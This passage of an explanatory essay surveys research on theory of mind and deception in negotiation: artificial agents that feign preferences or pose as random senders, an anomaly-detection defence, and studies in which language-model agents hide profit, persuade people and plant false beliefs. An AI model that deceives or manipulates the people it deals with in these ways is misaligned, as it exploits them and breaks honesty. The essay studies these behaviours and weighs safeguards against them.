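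The buyer feints because it can model the seller's reasoning and benefits from a low price, not because anyone programmed it to deceive. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind leads to deception only when the two sides' interests diverge. In the paperclip game, where their interests align, Ana used the same kind of reasoning to teach the robot what she wanted.

### What scepticism costs

A seller that reasons one level deeper still knows about the feint. It realises that every buyer will take an apple that is only one step away, whatever the buyer's tastes, so the choice carries no information. Alon and colleagues measure this with mutual information, the average amount that a choice reveals about the buyer's preferences. If every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely, nine naive buyers in ten take the nearby apple, and their choice carries

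−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Once all buyers take the apple, the figure is 0.

The sceptical seller therefore ignores the buyer's choice and prices both fruits at 5. The buyer who loves oranges still takes the apple, because the seller would read a nine-step walk to the orange as a sign of a strong preference and raise the price. Taking the apple no longer deceives the seller, but it still leaves the two sides with 9 points between them instead of the 10 they would have had if the buyer had eaten the orange.

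A buyer that reasons one level deeper than the sceptical seller finds almost no new ways to deceive it, and mostly behaves like the earlier buyer that feigned interest.

The seller stops trusting signals that are easy to fake, but it can still learn from ones that take more effort. If a buyer walks eight steps to an apple when an orange is two steps away, the seller can still conclude that the buyer really likes apples, because faking that preference would take six extra steps.

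In this market, losing them doesn't hurt the buyer, because it never wants the seller to know its tastes. In most negotiations, though, each side wants the other to know some of its preferences. The tenant who needs to move in before September would sign a longer lease in return, and the landlord would gladly accept. If the agency's software has learned that tenants feign urgency to distract from the rent, it will discount her message, and both sides will miss a trade they would have preferred. Alon and colleagues give no figure for this kind of loss, and their model couldn't produce one, because the buyer always has to buy something.

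### Why the victim cannot recognise the trick

The first seller is first-order, the buyer who fools it is second-order and the sceptical seller is third-order in the numbering used for Colored Trails. Alon and colleagues start counting at −1, so their labels are one lower. An agent in this framework models only partners of a lower order than itself. Bayes' rule can shift probability among those models but can't add a missing one.

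Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a repeated ultimatum game in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. In each of twelve rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round.

A first-order receiver can imagine two kinds of sender. One starts with offers near 0 and raises them when the receiver refuses, so the best response is to keep refusing until the offers are decent. The other makes random offers regardless of what the receiver does, so refusing is pointless and the receiver should accept whatever it is offered.

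A second-order sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a stingy sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The low offers don't expose the pretence, because a random sender is as likely to make them as any other series of offers. The receiver accepts them, although refusing would have forced the sender to offer more. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the smallest share the sender was willing to keep.

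People can be easy to deceive even though they aren't limited to a fixed list of models in this strict sense. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* describes humans as generally poor at detecting deception, and cites the theory that they assume by default that others are telling the truth. A person's role may matter as much as their ability. In a laboratory market in *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025), sellers understood and used misleading features while buyers seemed naive, even though both came from the same recruitment pool.

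Giving the receiver more depth helps only if the sender is deep too. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) put a third-order receiver into the same game. It saw through the second-order sender and got a better share than a first-order receiver did. But when the sender really was random, the third-order receiver took about five rounds to accept that it was, while a first-order receiver took two.

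The third-order receiver did worst against the simple stingy sender. It expected a schemer to open generously, so it mistook the low offers for random ones and accepted them. The sender would have offered more after a refusal, but the receiver never refused, so it never saw the evidence that would have corrected its mistake. The measured loss fell on the receiver, while the sender did very well from the mistake.

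### An alarm in place of an explanation

A victim that can't work out how a partner is deceiving it may still notice that something is wrong. Alon, Barnby and colleagues build a defence on this idea. Their receiver keeps a list of the types of sender it can imagine, and after each offer it keeps a type on the list only if

the type was still on the list before, **and** the offers look typical of it, **and** the receiver's winnings are in the range it would produce

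The receiver can judge whether a series of offers is typical by compressing it with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. A long run of offers of 0.1 compresses better than twelve random offers. The receiver then compares the result with the results for simulated offers from each type.

The test on winnings compares the receiver's total with what it would expect to earn from a random sender. A random sender offers half the money on average, so a receiver that accepts every offer should earn about 6 units in twelve rounds. It would earn less than 4 units in fewer than one game in twenty. A sender that pretends to be random while keeping nearly everything will push the total below 4 units.

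When the receiver has ruled out every type on its list, it stops using its beliefs about the sender and refuses every further offer, still without knowing whom it is facing. The refusals hurt both sides, and the threat works because a sender with a good model of the receiver can predict them.

In simulations, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. But the sender kept posing as random, and got better at it by varying its offers and keeping the receiver's total just inside the permitted range.

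With strict settings, the receiver also mistook a truly random sender for a deceiver and gave up the money it would have got. Against one of the two deceivers, some settings cut the receiver's own reward by more than half, and no setting was best against every sender. Alon and colleagues accurately describe the overall result as "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative)", since the defence narrows the gap partly by reducing the total reward.

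This check would be difficult for one person to use. A tenant signs a lease once every few years, so she has no series of offers to test, and she may not be able to walk away from the only flat she can afford. A regulator or a tenants' association that collected offers from thousands of negotiations could use it more easily. Alon and colleagues also suggest running such a check on the output of language models to flag answers that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this.

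### What language models do

Researchers gave all the agents described so far explicit models of each other. Language models have no such component that anyone can inspect, so evidence about whether they model others has to come from their behaviour.

Some of the evidence comes from comparing what agents write in private with what they send. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a classifier flagged agents for hiding their profit at average rates of 10% to 17%, depending on the model family and on whether the agent was buying or selling. These rates are rough, because the classifier was a language model and the researchers hadn't checked its labels against human judgements.

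Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a more direct test. A persuader has to get a listener to choose proposal A out of three. In one scenario, the proposals are AI policies that affect safety, the speed of development and public trust, and each listener cares about these differently. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the listener knows five. At the start, the listener prefers C. If it learned everything it would choose B. It will choose A only if it hears two particular facts and doesn't hear certain others, so talking at random rarely works. The chance that *n* random disclosures succeed is

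P = (7/9)ⁿ × [ 1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that would spoil the attempt, and the second is the chance of then disclosing both facts that help. A speaker who picks facts at random succeeds at most 7.5% of the time, when making six disclosures.

In the first experiment, the listener was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. In the second, people played listeners with assigned values. In the third, people kept their own views. The persuader was either a person or o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In half the conditions the researchers showed the persuader what the listener knew and wanted, and in the rest it had to find out. The table gives the rates of success:

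| Listener | Persuader's knowledge of the listener | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Had to find out | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Given | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Had to find out | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Given | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own views | Had to find out | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own views | Given | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the listener's state of mind, but far better than people when it didn't have to. It may have done badly in the harder condition because it started arguing before it knew enough to choose its arguments. In the transcripts from that condition, people asked about 6 questions per game and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked fewer than 5 questions and disclosed more than 5 facts. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in price negotiations, where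 strong models made good use of the other side's true traits but poor use of hints.

This weakness hardly mattered with human listeners. In the second experiment, o3 asked 0.4 questions per game when it had to find out the listener's mental state, and still succeeded about half the time. Moore and colleagues then calculated that the program would have chosen o3's proposal in 2% of the same conversations.

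So a machine can persuade people without first building a model of their minds. How it does so is less certain. Some listeners volunteered what they knew and wanted, so o3 did not have to ask. The listener program also stuck to its first choice whenever two options looked equally good, while people may have been happy to do the other player a favour. In the second experiment, people's choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and were better in 19% of games. In the third, o3 seems to have changed what some people valued, for instance by arguing that tight safety controls can hide problems.

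Knowing the listener may still help a persuader. The highest rate in the table, 94%, comes from the condition in which o3 had the listener's own survey answers. That figure is based on only 18 games, and the advantage over the hidden condition is not significant under looser rules for excluding games. (Moore and colleagues dropped more than half the games in both experiments with human listeners, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't fit their values.) Still, a company that keeps files on its customers is in the position of the persuader who is given the listener's answers.

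*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, a study from June 2026, tests persuasion without conversation. It reverses the Sally-Anne test, in which a model predicts where Sally will look for her marble. Here the model has to give Sally a particular belief by moving objects or sending people in and out of rooms. To give her a false belief, it might send her out before moving the marble. Harder tasks involve what one person believes about another's belief, or several beliefs at once.

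Six models and 40 people attempted 600 tasks set in places such as a hotel and a military base. GPT-5 passed about 80% and was the only model that did better than people, though its results varied more between settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed just under half of the tasks that called for a false belief.

Both the models and the people were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, because creating a false belief requires keeping somebody from seeing something. The researchers take this as a good sign for safety, but it is a weak one because the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other top models. A model didn't have to discover anything about its victims, who went wherever it sent them and believed whatever they saw. In that respect the tasks resemble the easier half of Moore and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-5's success doesn't show that it could fool people if it first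 had to find out what they knew.

There is broader evidence that AI can persuade people in ordinary conversation. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which language models changed people's views on policies and conspiracy theories, and influenced their consumer choices and charitable donations. Some studies also found the models more persuasive than people. But these experiments didn't control what information the models had about their listeners, so they can't show whether the models tailored their arguments or used ones that work on almost anyone. Moore and colleagues suspect that people may be better than o3 at persuading listeners who think an argument through, but they haven't tested this.

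### Safeguards and what they cost

One way to protect people is to limit what a machine may infer about them. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) models a consumer who cares about pairs (x, B), where x is the thing she chooses and B is what her choice reveals to an observer. She may pick something she likes less in order to keep a secret, as the buyer did with the apple.

If a limit stopped the seller in the fruit market from watching the first visit, the seller would have to price both fruits at 5. The buyer could then eat the orange straight away and buy another one later. The buyer would get a total of 5 and the seller would also get 5, so together they would have 10 again. The seller would lose nothing with a buyer who feigns, because watching that buyer earns it only 5 anyway. But watching earns it 9 from a naive buyer who loves oranges, so a seller with enough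 naive customers will want to keep watching, and somebody else would have to impose the limit.

Limits on what a machine may infer about a person would also reduce the benefits of modeling that person. The coding agent that kept a profile of its user, for example, would lose most of its advantage. A narrower rule could let a machine infer what a person cares about, which helps to find trades, but not the worst deal they would accept, which mostly helps to take a larger share. But the two are hard to separate. If the agency's software knows that the tenant must move before September, it can use this to find a good trade, but it also knows that she can't wait for a better offer. Limits on inference would also still allow a good deal of persuasion, since o3 persuaded people without knowing much about them.

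With disclosure, an agent keeps its model of a person but lets that person see it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues want person and machine to have explicit models of each other that both can see and change. A simple version is already possible. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, an agent that has introduced more than 11,000 online students to one another. If a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as her home. Under the proposed design, she can object, and the agent corrects the entry and explains how it made the mistake.

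SAMI and its users have the same goal, so neither has a reason to cheat. But in a negotiation, a tenant who can edit the software's estimate of her budget will lower it, and the software will learn to ignore her edits. Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that mutual theory of mind could cause harm in competitive settings. Full openness on both sides would also require the tenant to show her estimate of the landlord, which few negotiators would want to do.

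Leaving disclosure to the company is unlikely to work. Experiments summarised in *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* found that buyers often fail to treat a seller's silence as a bad sign, although in theory they should assume that a seller with good news would share it. The experiments also found that sellers profit by revealing only what is favourable. Customers would at least learn from a compulsory label that an assistant has a sponsor, though not which of its arguments to distrust.

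A third safeguard is an agent that represents the person alone. The tenant could have her own software deal with the agency's, which would then face an agent that reasons about others' minds as deeply as it does and would never see how she reacts. The Colored Trails simulations support this, because second-order agents took the larger share when dealing with first-order agents but divided the gain fairly evenly with each other.

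Her agent would need the full partner model that the other safeguards restrict, and she would have to be sure that nobody else was paying it. Other people may also treat the agent worse than they would treat her, as they did the players labelled as AI. The largest drawback could be that the problem from the fruit market recurs between machines. Two agents that each expect the other to bluff will give less weight to each other's easily sent signals, including true ones about moving dates.

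Heller and Mohlin (2020), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, suggest a different target. In their model, preferences evolve together with the ability to deceive. Deeper reasoning is costly, but it lets an individual deceive shallower partners in some encounters. Under certain assumptions, they show that an efficient outcome is stable if and only if

gain from deviating alone < effective cost of deception

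By this reasoning, a rule can protect cooperation without restricting what anyone infers, as long as it penalizes deception heavily enough. If the agency's software claims that another applicant has offered 1,000 euros, the tenant's side could ask for proof, with a penalty if the applicant doesn't exist. The tenant could also back up her claim of urgency with a deposit that she loses if she doesn't move in by September. The sceptical seller still believed a buyer who walked eight steps for an apple, and it would have reason to believe her too. But a tenant with no savings may be telling the truth and be unable to pay the deposit that would show it.
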